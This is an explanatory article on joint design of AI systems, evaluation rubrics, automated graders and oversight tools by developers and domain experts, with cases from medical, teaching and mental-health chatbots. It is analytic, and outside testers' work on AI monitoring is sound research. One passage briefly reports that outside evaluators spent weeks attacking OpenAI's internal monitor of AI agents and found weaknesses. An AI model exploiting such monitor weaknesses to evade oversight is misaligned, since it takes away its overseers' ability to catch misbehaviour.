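# Joint design of AI systems, evaluators and safety tooling by developers and domain experts

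## What joint design means and who takes part

Joint design, or co-design, is work in which the developers of an AI system and specialists from outside the development team share decisions about the system, its tests or its safeguards while there is still time to change them. Developers involve these specialists for knowledge they lack themselves. Engineers know how to train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, but a doctor is likely to notice sooner that a fluent answer about chest pain leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. Teachers, nuclear specialists and professional AI testers are likewise quicker to notice problems in their own fields. Companies tend to use the word "collaboration" for very different arrangements, from paying doctors to mark answers to letting an outside organisation read internal documents.

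### A medical chatbot, decision by decision

OpenAI has published a fair amount about the doctors who work on its chatbot, ChatGPT. It reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 230 million people ask the chatbot health questions each week, and that the company's network includes more than 260 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. A doctor could join such a project at any of six decisions.

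The earliest stage is the choice of problem. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, can compare insurance plans for a user (HIT Consultant, 2026). A doctor with a say at that stage might have put the effort elsewhere. The data come next, both the conversations the model learns from and those the developer tests it on. For HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of medical answers from May 2025, the company and 262 doctors created 5,000 realistic conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

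Someone then has to set rules for the answers, such as when the chatbot should ask for more context and when it should send the user to an emergency department. OpenAI's physicians describe ideal behaviour and point out failures. Their comments on more than 700,000 sample answers also inform the fourth decision, which is what to put in the rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer.

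Less public information is available about the fifth decision, the release threshold. This would be a figure, set in advance, for how many missed warning signs OpenAI would tolerate before it held a model back. OpenAI's account contains neither such a figure nor the name of anyone who would set it. The company did have physicians write their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with the models' answers, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, above those of the physicians.

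The sixth decision concerns monitoring after release. OpenAI runs automated monitors over live conversations, and it reported that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It gave no starting rate, so readers cannot tell how common these problems were. A doctor could decide what the monitor should flag and which errors are bad enough to justify withdrawing a model.

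The same doctors can take part at several of these points. Becker's reported in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, citing a company spokesperson, that many of the physicians behind ChatGPT Health also worked on HealthBench. Some would welcome this overlap between the people who shaped the product and those who shaped its test, while others would call it a fault.

### The people and the programs

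A developer is the company or team that builds an AI system and decides on its release, though several companies may share the job. In October 2024 the non-profit Partnership on AI and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, held a workshop on testing. Participants distinguished firms that train a general model, firms that adapt it, sites that host it and firms that build it into a product. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* records their view that each needs its own kind of test. This division makes joint design harder in practice, because a doctor who advises the firm that makes a hospital's chatbot may have no contact with the company that trained the underlying model.

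A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field where people use the system or where it could do harm. For example, a nuclear physicist who never needs a chatbot at work may still be the best judge of whether its answer would help someone build a weapon.

An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system or reviews its developer's safety work, such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. An automated grader is a program, usually a language model, that scores another model's answers. HealthBench's grader, which is based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, applies 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote, according to the news site TechRound. People often use "evaluator" for both, but METR can ask for a document, turn down a job or publish its disagreement, and a grader can't. Whoever chose to rely on a grader is responsible for its mistakes.

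Safety tooling means the tests, monitors, reporting channels and classifiers that all these people build and use to find or stop harmful behaviour. Classifiers are programs that sort content into categories such as concerning and benign.

Developers can keep working with outsiders after a system is released. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divided the supervision of a running system among an operator who watches single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer. For a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, emergency clinicians would check what the tool flags, a senior radiologist would audit their decisions, and a safety officer would watch for a gradual loss of accuracy. They also warned that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm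 without giving them the means to do so.

### What can the outsider change?

That warning suggests sorting the many activities called collaboration by what the outsider can change in each.

In joint design, domain experts can change the design itself, for example by striking out a criterion or raising a threshold before the developer has fixed it. Annotation and consultation give them less control. A doctor who marks an answer as unsafe changes one entry in a data set, after the developer has settled the questions, the categories and how the result will be used. An expert who is consulted can change the developer's mind, but only if the developer listens.

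An auditor comes in after the main decisions have been made and can change what others believe about them, and sometimes what the developer claims. In 2026 METR reviewed a section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the danger of AI systems automating research and development. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and its updated review already took those expected revisions into account. An audit may also lead a developer to change the model itself, but the developer makes that decision.

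Giving domain experts a place on a project group does little by itself to give them influence over the design. In the 1970s the Swedish State Railways planned a computer system, ISA-KLAR, for its engine repair shop in Örebro, which would issue work orders so detailed that they listed the removal of single bolts. Management gave the union at least one place on every project group. Ehn, who worked on the union's side, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the union's chances of influencing the design through those groups were "more or less illusory", because the question of how the shop should plan its work was never on the agenda. The union then ran its own investigation and, with support from its central organisation, demanded that the system stop until the two sides had an agreement. Management officially accepted this and appointed new planning groups, in which the repair workers in practice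 did the design work. A technical specialist reviewed their proposals and made only minor adjustments.

By the same test, much of the reviewing at OpenAI looks like annotation. It becomes more like joint design when a physician's comment becomes a criterion in a rubric, because the criterion affects everything OpenAI later measures with it. How much more depends on whose view prevails when a physician and a researcher disagree about a criterion, and OpenAI does not explain this in its account.

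### Six arrangements

Most outside experts work with a developer under one of six arrangements. The terms below are typical, but individual contracts differ. For employed experts, government partners and advisory councils, the terms are a rough guide to common practice and do not come from any one agreement. Employed experts are on the developer's payroll and are outsiders only in the loose sense that they come from another profession.

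| Arrangement | Who usually pays | What the outsider sees | What they can change | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed expert | The developer, as salary | Much of what the rest of the project team sees | Data, rules and tests, as far as managers agree | Only what the employer clears |
| Paid expert panel | The developer, by the hour or the task | Sample answers and draft criteria, seldom the debate about release | Single labels, and the rubric where the developer adopts their criteria | Usually little without the developer's consent |
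| Government partner | The public budget | The model, often before release | Tests and classifiers in its field; the release itself only where the law gives it that power | What secrecy rules and the agreement with the developer permit |
| Outside evaluator | Donors, a government or the developer | The model or a safety report, with selected non-public evidence | The developer's claims, and its plans if it accepts the criticism | Its own findings, often after redaction (the removal of confidential passages) |
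| Embedded evaluator | Its home organisation or the developer | Internal systems and staff at work | Tests and monitors, by exposing faults that staff can still repair | Findings, on terms agreed before the work starts |
| Advisory council | The developer, as fees or expenses | What the developer chooses to present | Nothing directly | Members' own opinions, within any confidentiality agreement |

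The terms for outside evaluators are the best documented. To review the Anthropic report, METR read five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In a separate pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and no right to approve its publication. METR considered the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement.

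Evaluators who work on a company's internal systems can test its safeguards more directly. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

### Scandinavian unions and medical expert systems

The Örebro case belongs to a series of projects that began in 1970, when the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union started its own research on computers at work. The unions found that they had only limited influence over how machines were introduced, partly because the available technology left few good choices. So in 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union joined researchers in Sweden and Denmark to design new tools for newspaper page layout, in a project called UTOPIA. Five union members took part. The researchers'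 diagrams of information flows meant little to them, and the work improved once they could lay out pages on mock-ups, which included wooden computer mice and a cardboard laser printer. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out the resulting image system, but in *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who took part in the project, valued the method above the tool.

Medical AI in the same period ran into a shortage of expert time. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics using if-then rules from specialists. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the program's builders, describes the loop they used to improve it. The expert told a "knowledge engineer" which rules to add, and the engineer changed the program and reran old cases. The two discussed whatever had gone wrong, and the expert then tried new cases until something else failed. The builders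 considered the slowness of this loop one of the key problems of the project. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they called knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck" and observed that experts seemed to have less time to give as the subject grew more complex. They had no tool for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts, so they appointed a "czar" to keep the rules consistent. MYCIN made good decisions in studies, but its builders never ran the trial they had planned on hospital wards.

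### Five views and three questions

People who work on AI disagree about who should design with whom, partly because of two older problems, experts' lack of power and lack of time. Some want specialists and developers to share decisions from the choice of problem onwards, because mistakes at that stage are hard to repair later. Others would use experts' limited time to write the standard, usually a rubric, and let automated graders apply it. A third group thinks people who help build a system are poor judges of it, so testers should stay separate and, as workshop participants at Partnership on AI recommended, keep some test questions from the developer. Supporters of embedded evaluators reply that testers cannot judge what the developer does not show them, and want independent people working inside the company. The most sceptical view is that experts will change little unless they can alter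 or stop a system, even if they join early and see a great deal of the work.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether involving experts early makes systems safer, or mostly makes them more pleasant to use and easier to sell. The second is whether partners can build a safeguard together without sharing their secrets, since a weapons laboratory cannot hand over classified knowledge and a developer will not hand over its users' conversations. The third is who decides when the partners' goals diverge, for example when a doctor wants more testing but the company has already announced a release date.

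## The case for designing together from the start

Supporters of early joint design argue that the most serious mistakes in an AI project happen before anyone trains a model, when the team chooses the problem and decides what counts as a good answer. Engineers can retrain a model that does badly on a test, but if the test measures the wrong thing, a model can pass it and still fail its users. On this view, domain experts should help make these early choices, because by the time they see a finished system, a mistake will already have shaped the training data, the tests and the model.

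A hospital may want to find patients who need extra care, but no database records "need", so its data scientists have to predict something else, such as the cost of each patient's care. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the team cares about. Someone who is seriously ill but seldom gets to see a doctor costs little, so the model would rank that person as healthy. Comparing predicted costs with actual ones would not reveal the error, but a nurse might well spot it at the first design meeting.

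Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose such targets. They mostly made do with the data they already had. They wanted a target that captured the intended idea, but it also had to be simple, predictable and usable in other settings, and to require few resources. When one target proved too hard to predict, they sometimes swapped it for another. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls a related error "target substitution", in which an easier question replaces a hard one. If someone asks whether a treatment reduces deaths, an AI system may build a model that predicts deaths and report how much weight the model gives the treatment. That doesn't answer the question, since doctors may give the treatment mainly to their sickest patients.

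For a chatbot, the target is usually a set of rules or a rubric, and choosing it involves deciding what matters, as *AI Thinking* (2024) argues of AI problems in general. An engineer could build a legal chatbot that advises its users or one that only explains their options, but which one to build is partly a question of professional responsibility.

The claim about cost has less evidence behind it. *IACDM* (2026), which describes a method for AI-assisted programming, estimates that understanding the wrong problem costs orders of magnitude more than understanding the right one slowly. The paper compares this estimate with Boehm's cost curves for software changes, which date from 1986, long before language models.

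Interviews with product teams support a weaker claim, that teams often can't tell from a bad test result what to repair. In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built on existing language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Some had test results but couldn't use them to improve the product. They couldn't tell whether a failure came from their instructions to the model, the documents it retrieved or the model itself. Late tests can still be useful. The hospital could discover its mistake by comparing the model's ranking with patients' chronic illnesses, but it would then need a new target and probably a new model.

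### The working cycle

The work goes in rounds of roughly seven steps each, since few supporters expect experts to get everything right in one meeting. Zuzi, a chatbot that the organisation Kwanele is building for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa, illustrates several of these steps. The Mozilla Foundation published an account of two online workshops, each two hours long, in which community members helped work out how to test the chatbot.

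1. The partners agree on the task. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) puts this step first because the initial question is often too vague to answer. One check is to explain the problem back to the experts in the language of their field and let them correct it. *IACDM* recommends a version of this, and concedes that it cannot catch a misunderstanding that both sides share. Kwanele wanted Zuzi to explain the law, guide people to help and talk with them somewhat as a therapist would.

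2. They list possible failures. The organisers wrote five scenarios about a fictional person, K, who was looking for legal information and support, and added an unexpected event to each. The discussions brought up wrong answers to specific legal questions, slang and misspellings that the chatbot might not understand, and dropped connections. An engineer might consider a dropped connection a minor fault, but a survivor who has to tell her story again could relive the trauma.

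3. They draft rules for the system's behaviour, such as when Zuzi should hand over to a person.

4. They turn the rules into criteria for scoring answers. As van der Maden and colleagues point out, a team has to decide separately what to judge, how to measure it and what score is good enough. People who agree that accuracy matters may still disagree about whether 95% will do.

5. Experts and an automated grader score the same answers. Where the scores differ, the partners check whether the criterion is unclear, since the program may apply it in a way that its author never intended.

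6. They try out the system. In Kwanele's second workshop, community members invented their own characters and put those characters' questions to Zuzi.

7. They revise, starting from whichever step caused the trouble. The Zuzi workshops raised the worry that users would expect emotional support that a chatbot can't provide. That could send Kwanele back to the first step, to reconsider whether Zuzi should act as a therapist at all.

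If experts leave after the fourth step, other people will decide how to apply the standard they helped write and when to change it. Kwanele's director described the workshops as the first in an ongoing process, so they offer little evidence about the later steps.

### Twelve weeks with a teaching chatbot

A university project shows what can happen to the whole cycle when time runs short. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) follows a team at a private US university building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise lecturers on classroom problems. The first author joined the team from June to August 2025, attended its daily meetings, read its messages and recorded 70.8 hours of observation.

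The team's three developers worked with the university's teaching and learning centre, whose consultants already gave lecturers this kind of advice in person. An education scholar at the centre set the project's overall goals. Before the observation began, the developers interviewed several consultants and held a workshop to sketch possible features. So the experts did have a say in choosing the problem.

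The developers first hoped to record real consultations to train the chatbot and judge its answers. They dropped the idea when they learned that recording could change the conversations, discourage lecturers from coming and damage their trust in the consultants. Lecturers sometimes bring problems to the centre that could harm their careers. Recording would also have meant extra work, such as obtaining consent, and the centre saw no direct benefit in it. This favours early involvement, because a team that knew less about the centre might have gone ahead with recording.

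Next the developers staged consultations with four people who had classroom experience. The transcripts needed a lot of cleaning, and people talked differently from how they would type to a chatbot. The developers then built a simulator that simulated a lecturer with a question while a real consultant typed the advice. They recruited 18 experts, paid them by the hour and collected more than 130 dialogues.

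These dialogues were useful for testing, but there were too few for training. The developers therefore generated conversations that imitated the experts' work, expanding the data set to 1,000 dialogues, most of them synthetic. They had no time to check the synthetic conversations directly and looked only at the chatbot's answers after training, so bad teaching advice could have entered the training data without any consultant seeing it.

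#### Small edits to the rubric

The developers also wrote the first draft of the rubric, using good-practice advice they found online. They considered the draft too generic. One of them guessed that it would score six out of ten and that experts could raise the score to about nine.

Two paid experts attended each of three 90-minute workshops. They read the draft and suggested changes in a shared document, compared some of the chatbot's answers with the automated grader's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves. Their edits made the criteria more descriptive, especially the questions that guided the grader. Where they disagreed with the grader's scores, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales or added context.

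The experts did not restructure the rubric. A practical reason, according to Szymanski and colleagues, was that the workshop had no way to rerun the grader after an edit. An expert who reworded a criterion couldn't see whether the scores moved closer to their own judgement, and so had little basis for trying larger changes. One expert asked to edit the text live and see new scores straight away.

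The task was also confusing. The experts had to improve criteria that one program would use to judge another, and some kept returning to what they wanted from the chatbot. One said it took a while to work out what the group was evaluating. Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to connect them with experience at work. The draft may also have needed only small changes. The study can't rule this out, because nobody tested the chatbot with a rubric that experts had written from scratch.

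#### How the developers took over

The team had planned to compare experts' ratings of the chatbot's answers with the grader's. Each expert had to read a full conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over the rating because they had more time and believed that, after the workshops, they knew roughly how the experts would apply the criteria.

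The developers then adjusted the grader's instructions until its scores came closer to their own ratings and those of the experts. This meant they were partly matching the grader to their own idea of what an expert would say. If they had misunderstood a criterion, the grader could have repeated their mistake, and they would have seen the close agreement as success.

The developers also judged how important a criterion was by whether it separated InstructAI from a standard GPT model. If most scores were perfect, the technical lead explained, "maybe that criterion is not important". A consultant, had one been present, might have objected to this rule. It makes sense for choosing between two models but is a poor rule for safety, because a chatbot may meet a confidentiality criterion almost every time and do serious harm the one time it doesn't.

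The study therefore gives the argument mixed support. The experts made the criteria more specific, in ways the developers said they could not manage alone. But the developers drafted the rubric, approved the synthetic data without reading it through and did much of the final rating, mostly because they were short of time. Szymanski and colleagues observed one team at one university, with no second team for comparison, and stopped before the chatbot's release. They can show how the experts' influence shrank, but not whether this made the chatbot worse.

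#### Fatigue, trust and giving away knowledge

The experts had several reasons to take part, including curiosity, pay and trust in the university. Some said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. One, a self-described AI sceptic, was glad to be invited because it widened the range of opinions.

Using the simulator tired the consultants. One worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and got through two or three conversations before the problems began to repeat. This consultant chose the more unusual problems to stay interested and suggested that speaking would be easier than typing. Szymanski and colleagues add that short typed answers may miss much of the reasoning behind a consultant's advice. If so, a tired expert provides fewer dialogues and probably shallower ones.

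The same consultant felt uneasy about handing over knowledge to a program that might compete for the job, saying, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could replace them, since their work depends on discretion and personal trust. But once the team had used the experts' dialogues to generate synthetic ones, it was hard to trace what each expert had contributed. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that name each planned use, agreements that limit reuse, and regular expert reviews of synthetic data. A company would need such terms even more than the university did, because it could not rely on the loyalty that made these experts willing to help.

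### Rules that experts can try out

The problem of editing without seeing the effect had already come up at OpenAI. From January to April 2024, nine clinical mental health specialists took part in 19 online workshops on how a model should respond to mental health questions. They sorted example questions into categories, then drafted rules and voted on them. Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed the work over 15 weeks and described it in *PolicyPad* (2025).

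The people drafting the rules had no model that followed them, so they couldn't check whether a rule worked or had side effects. One specialist worried that a rule that sounded good might have unforeseen consequences. The group also spent a lot of time on the exact wording of labels. The discussion became more productive when they had sample conversations to discuss. One conversation about dark thoughts led a specialist to propose that the chatbot ask how serious the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and who could offer support.

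Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared editor, and improved it over three sessions with the same specialists. Work in PolicyPad follows a short version of the cycle:

1. The group reads a few realistic conversations between a user and a chatbot.
2. It agrees on what good rules should look like, for instance that they should reflect professional practice.
3. It drafts the rules together.
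4. Each member tests the draft on a model that has the rules in its instructions, and the group uses the results to revise them.

The group can also rewrite a bad answer directly, and a language model then suggests a rule that would lead to the better version.

In the trial, 22 experts in mental health and law worked in eight small groups, each spending 25 minutes writing rules in PolicyPad and 25 minutes in a simpler editor. Feng and colleagues compared the results with rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had published and with principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. They judged 40 of the statements from PolicyPad (51.9%) to be new, compared with 10 from the simpler editor (18.2%). One group of lawyers wanted the model to ask which jurisdiction a user was in before giving a full answer. Another wanted it to answer questions about what a user can do but leave questions about what the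 user should do to a lawyer.

New rules aren't necessarily better. When experts rated the rules of another group in their field, they gave both sets similar marks for importance and for how much they agreed with them. Novelty was also hard to judge, and the two people who made the final decisions agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. The participants accepted every rule the language model suggested, so some of the novelty may have come from the model. Five of the mental health experts had also taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more comfortable with the tool.

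Both editors let the experts test their rules on a model, so the comparison does not measure the value of seeing a rule's effect either. PolicyPad added built-in conversations, quality checks and suggested rules. The support for live testing comes from observing the groups, where experts using either editor noticed unwanted behaviour, changed a rule and saw the answer change. The teaching consultants had no chance to test their criteria this way.

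The early start that Feng and colleagues propose is also fairly modest. They would bring experts in after the developer has given a model its basic safety training, but before the developer spends heavily on training it to follow a detailed set of rules. A company could do this with a model it already has, but experts would have no say in whether to build that model or what to use it for.

### Checking an AI grader

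Another set of workshops was about experts' work once a system is running. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to supervise an AI system that marked student tests. The participants worked in four groups of three, and each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, they had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer.

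Most participants began re-marking every answer themselves. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless. One psychologist knew that the task was to oversee the AI, but said "I reverted to old habits of grading exams" and blamed the layout of the answers. When the groups discussed what would have helped, they said they wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its marks, to make a meaningful contribution, and to have contact with other people or with the AI.

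In the second session they drew screens on paper. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only a button for finishing the task, because a choice beside every answer invites people to mark it again. All four groups sorted or grouped the answers so that a supervisor could concentrate on some of them, such as those from students who had just missed the pass mark. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design to produce 12 points for designers to consider.

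This is good evidence for involving users before anyone writes the software. A developer who has to provide human oversight could easily put an "accept" button next to every result and assume that was enough. By trying out the work, the participants discovered that such a button might draw them back into marking, and they did so while the design was still on paper and very easy to change.

But nobody tested whether the new screens would help people catch more of the AI's mistakes. Some of the ideas might make oversight worse. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, and another added a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may make supervisors biased or too trusting. The participants knew how to mark an exam but had hardly ever used AI for it, and they could not be sure which features would make them better supervisors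 and which would only make the work more enjoyable.

### Objections to starting early

None of these projects compared a team that involved experts early with a similar team that brought them in later, so the case for starting early rests on reasoning about targets and a few close observations. Determining whether patients or other users come to less harm would also require evidence about outcomes.

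Some research on targets also suggests that teams can't settle everything at the start. According to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), Passi and Barocas's study of data scientists at work found that choosing a target takes judgement and negotiation. Guerdan and colleagues report that the team in that study kept changing its prediction task over 18 months as it learned what its data could support. An expert who helps choose a target in the first week and then leaves may have no influence on the final target. Supporters of joint design can accept this, since their cycle returns to the task when necessary, but experts have to stay involved.

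Experts also disagree with each other. In the PolicyPad trial, mental health experts differed over whether a model should behave like a therapist, and lawyers differed over whether it should suggest what a user should do next. People in the same group rarely challenged each other, and Feng and colleagues think this may have been out of politeness. With only two experts at each workshop, the teaching chatbot team could easily have missed a disagreement that was common among consultants. A "czar" like MYCIN's can settle such conflicts, but only by giving one person's view more weight than the others'.

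The most practical objection is that few teams have the time. Van der Maden and colleagues cite research at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual work and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their systems. Such a team has little time to organise workshops or explain an automated grader to teachers.

Supporters could fairly reply that the teaching chatbot had too little joint design, and that the developers would not have needed to guess at expert ratings if they had planned for the experts' time. But the team had advantages that many companies lack, including experts at the same university who trusted it and wanted the project to succeed. It still ran out of expert time at the rating stage, where the work was most repetitive. A developer who wants experts to share those later decisions would have to reserve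 and pay for their time before the project starts, and find a less tiring way for them to do the rating.

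## The case for experts writing the standard and machines applying it

The teaching chatbot's developers rated answers themselves because rating took more time than the experts could give. People who favour rubrics would have automated the rating from the start. Experts would only write the criteria, and an automated grader would apply them to every answer, in both testing and training models.

Machine marking is attractive because there is so much to mark. A physician who needed one minute for each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would spend about 800 hours marking a single model, and would have to start again when the next version came out. Training can require even more marking. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for this kind of grading, includes a small training run in which, going by the published settings, a model wrote about 12,800 answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked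 each answer against an average of about seven expert-curated criteria, and the marking cost about $12 in total.

Outsiders can also inspect a written standard. OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and criteria, so a hospital that disagrees with how the test treats chest pain can find the criterion and dispute it. Shah, a researcher who works on MedHELM, another set of medical tests, called grading against physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

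### How HealthBench scores an answer

Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation in HealthBench, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each conversation ends with a question from the user, which the model under test answers. The grader then decides whether the answer meets each criterion in the rubric. A criterion is worth up to ten points, or carries a penalty if it describes something that would mislead the user, according to TechRound. The score is the points the answer earns divided by the maximum possible.

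Suppose a user writes that his father has had chest pain for an hour. The rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for using plain language, and subtract 8 for suggesting a painkiller and rest. An answer in plain language might tell him to call an ambulance but also say that he could first see whether a painkiller and rest help. It meets the first, third and fourth criteria, so it gets 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points. The maximum counts only the positive criteria, which add up to 18, so the score is 5/18, or 0.28.

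An answer that only asks about other symptoms also collects 5 points and scores 0.28. Both answers get the same score, although one gives dangerous advice alongside good advice and the other gives hardly any advice. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen whenever a grader adds up points, because different combinations of criteria can produce the same total. A developer who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice has to count the penalties separately.

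Besides the criteria for single conversations, HealthBench has 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many conversations. They cover, for example, when to refer someone to emergency care and when to ask for more context. According to the news site AiNews, a smaller version of the test, HealthBench Consensus, uses 3,671 conversations and includes a criterion only if most of the physicians who reviewed it thought it appropriate for the conversation.

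### Why raw agreement misleads

None of this saves any expert time unless the grader marks roughly as a physician would. The obvious way to find out is to have both mark the same answers and count how often they agree. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 75 | 10 |
| Expert fails | 5 | 10 |

The two agree on 85 of the 100 answers. But a program that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the expert just as often, because the expert passed 85 of them.

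Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance. The expert passes 85% of the answers and the grader passes 80%. If the grader passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass 68% of the answers (0.85 × 0.80) and both would fail 3% (0.15 × 0.20), so they would agree on 71% by chance. The real grader's agreement with the expert is 14 points higher, out of a possible 29, which gives a kappa of about 0.48. The program that passes everything has a kappa of zero.

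For safety, the bottom row of the table matters most. The grader passed 5 of the 15 answers that the expert failed, so a third of the answers an expert would have stopped got through. The developer can't learn this from either the 85% or the 0.48.

HealthBench uses a different measure, macro-F1, which averages separate scores for agreement on passes and on fails. The score for passes is twice the number of joint passes divided by the sum of the two markers' pass counts, here 150/165, or 0.91. The same calculation for fails gives 20/35, or 0.57, so the average is 0.74. The program that passes everything scores only 0.46, because it never agrees with the expert about a fail.

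OpenAI's actual grader scored 0.709, a little below the invented one. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the data OpenAI released from its check of the grader. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Raw agreement would be a poor test here too, because the physicians decided that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, and a program that always output "met" would match 77% of their judgments.

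OpenAI defends the grader by arguing that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, giving a range of 55% to 75% for both. The physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, so the range probably comes from a stricter measure than raw agreement. This is a reasonable standard, since no developer can expect a program to agree with doctors who don't agree among themselves. But equal rates of agreement can hide different kinds of mistake. Two physicians may differ in judgment because one is more cautious, whereas a grader may differ from them because it misreads the same phrase every time.

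The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, which are probably the easiest to apply consistently because several physicians had looked at them. It therefore provides little evidence about the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, compared its grader with two groups of doctors. One had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. The GPT-5.1-based grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against the other. The grader's score therefore depends on which doctors the developer hires to check it.

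### HealthBench in 2026

OpenAI has since released a harder test for clinical work, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its examples come from doctors who looked for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise appear. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals, and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Physicians' answers, again written with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

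These scores are already somewhat old, since OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* for its newer model in September 2026.

Physicians scored only 43.7, which is odd because physicians also wrote the rubrics. Doctors may write worse answers than GPT-5.4, or a doctor listing everything a good answer could contain may have different priorities from a doctor writing one. A rubric mostly gives points for what an answer includes, so a short reply that a colleague would find adequate can score lower than a long one. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. OpenAI also built the test on which its own product came first, which raises a separate dispute about who should own a benchmark.

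### GDPval and the comparison of finished work

OpenAI has also tried a method without rubrics. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as producing a legal document, a spreadsheet or a design file. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and people.

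This lets experts use knowledge they would struggle to write down. A consultant can reject a presentation because it would embarrass the firm in front of a client, even if nobody thought to make that a criterion. The graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness.

But it takes a great deal of expert time, which is the problem supporters of rubrics want to solve. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at every task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. If each comparison took a separate hour, evaluating one model would take about 2,000 hours of professional work.

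Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance agreement on their scale is 50%, so the experts beat chance by 21 points and the grader by 16, about a quarter less. The grader was itself an OpenAI model, and it did worse on the output of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. It often could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks reliably, for instance because they needed internet access. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper substitute but still recommends human experts.

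The two methods could be used to check each other. If professionals keep preferring the answer with the lower rubric score, the rubric is probably missing something.

### Criteria that change as people mark

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often can't write down what they want before they see what the model does, although the plan assumes that experts can. They watched nine industry practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to build automated checks for a simple task, in which a language model picked out the names of people, companies and the like from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, asked the participants to mark some outputs as good or bad, and then chose the checks that best matched their marks.

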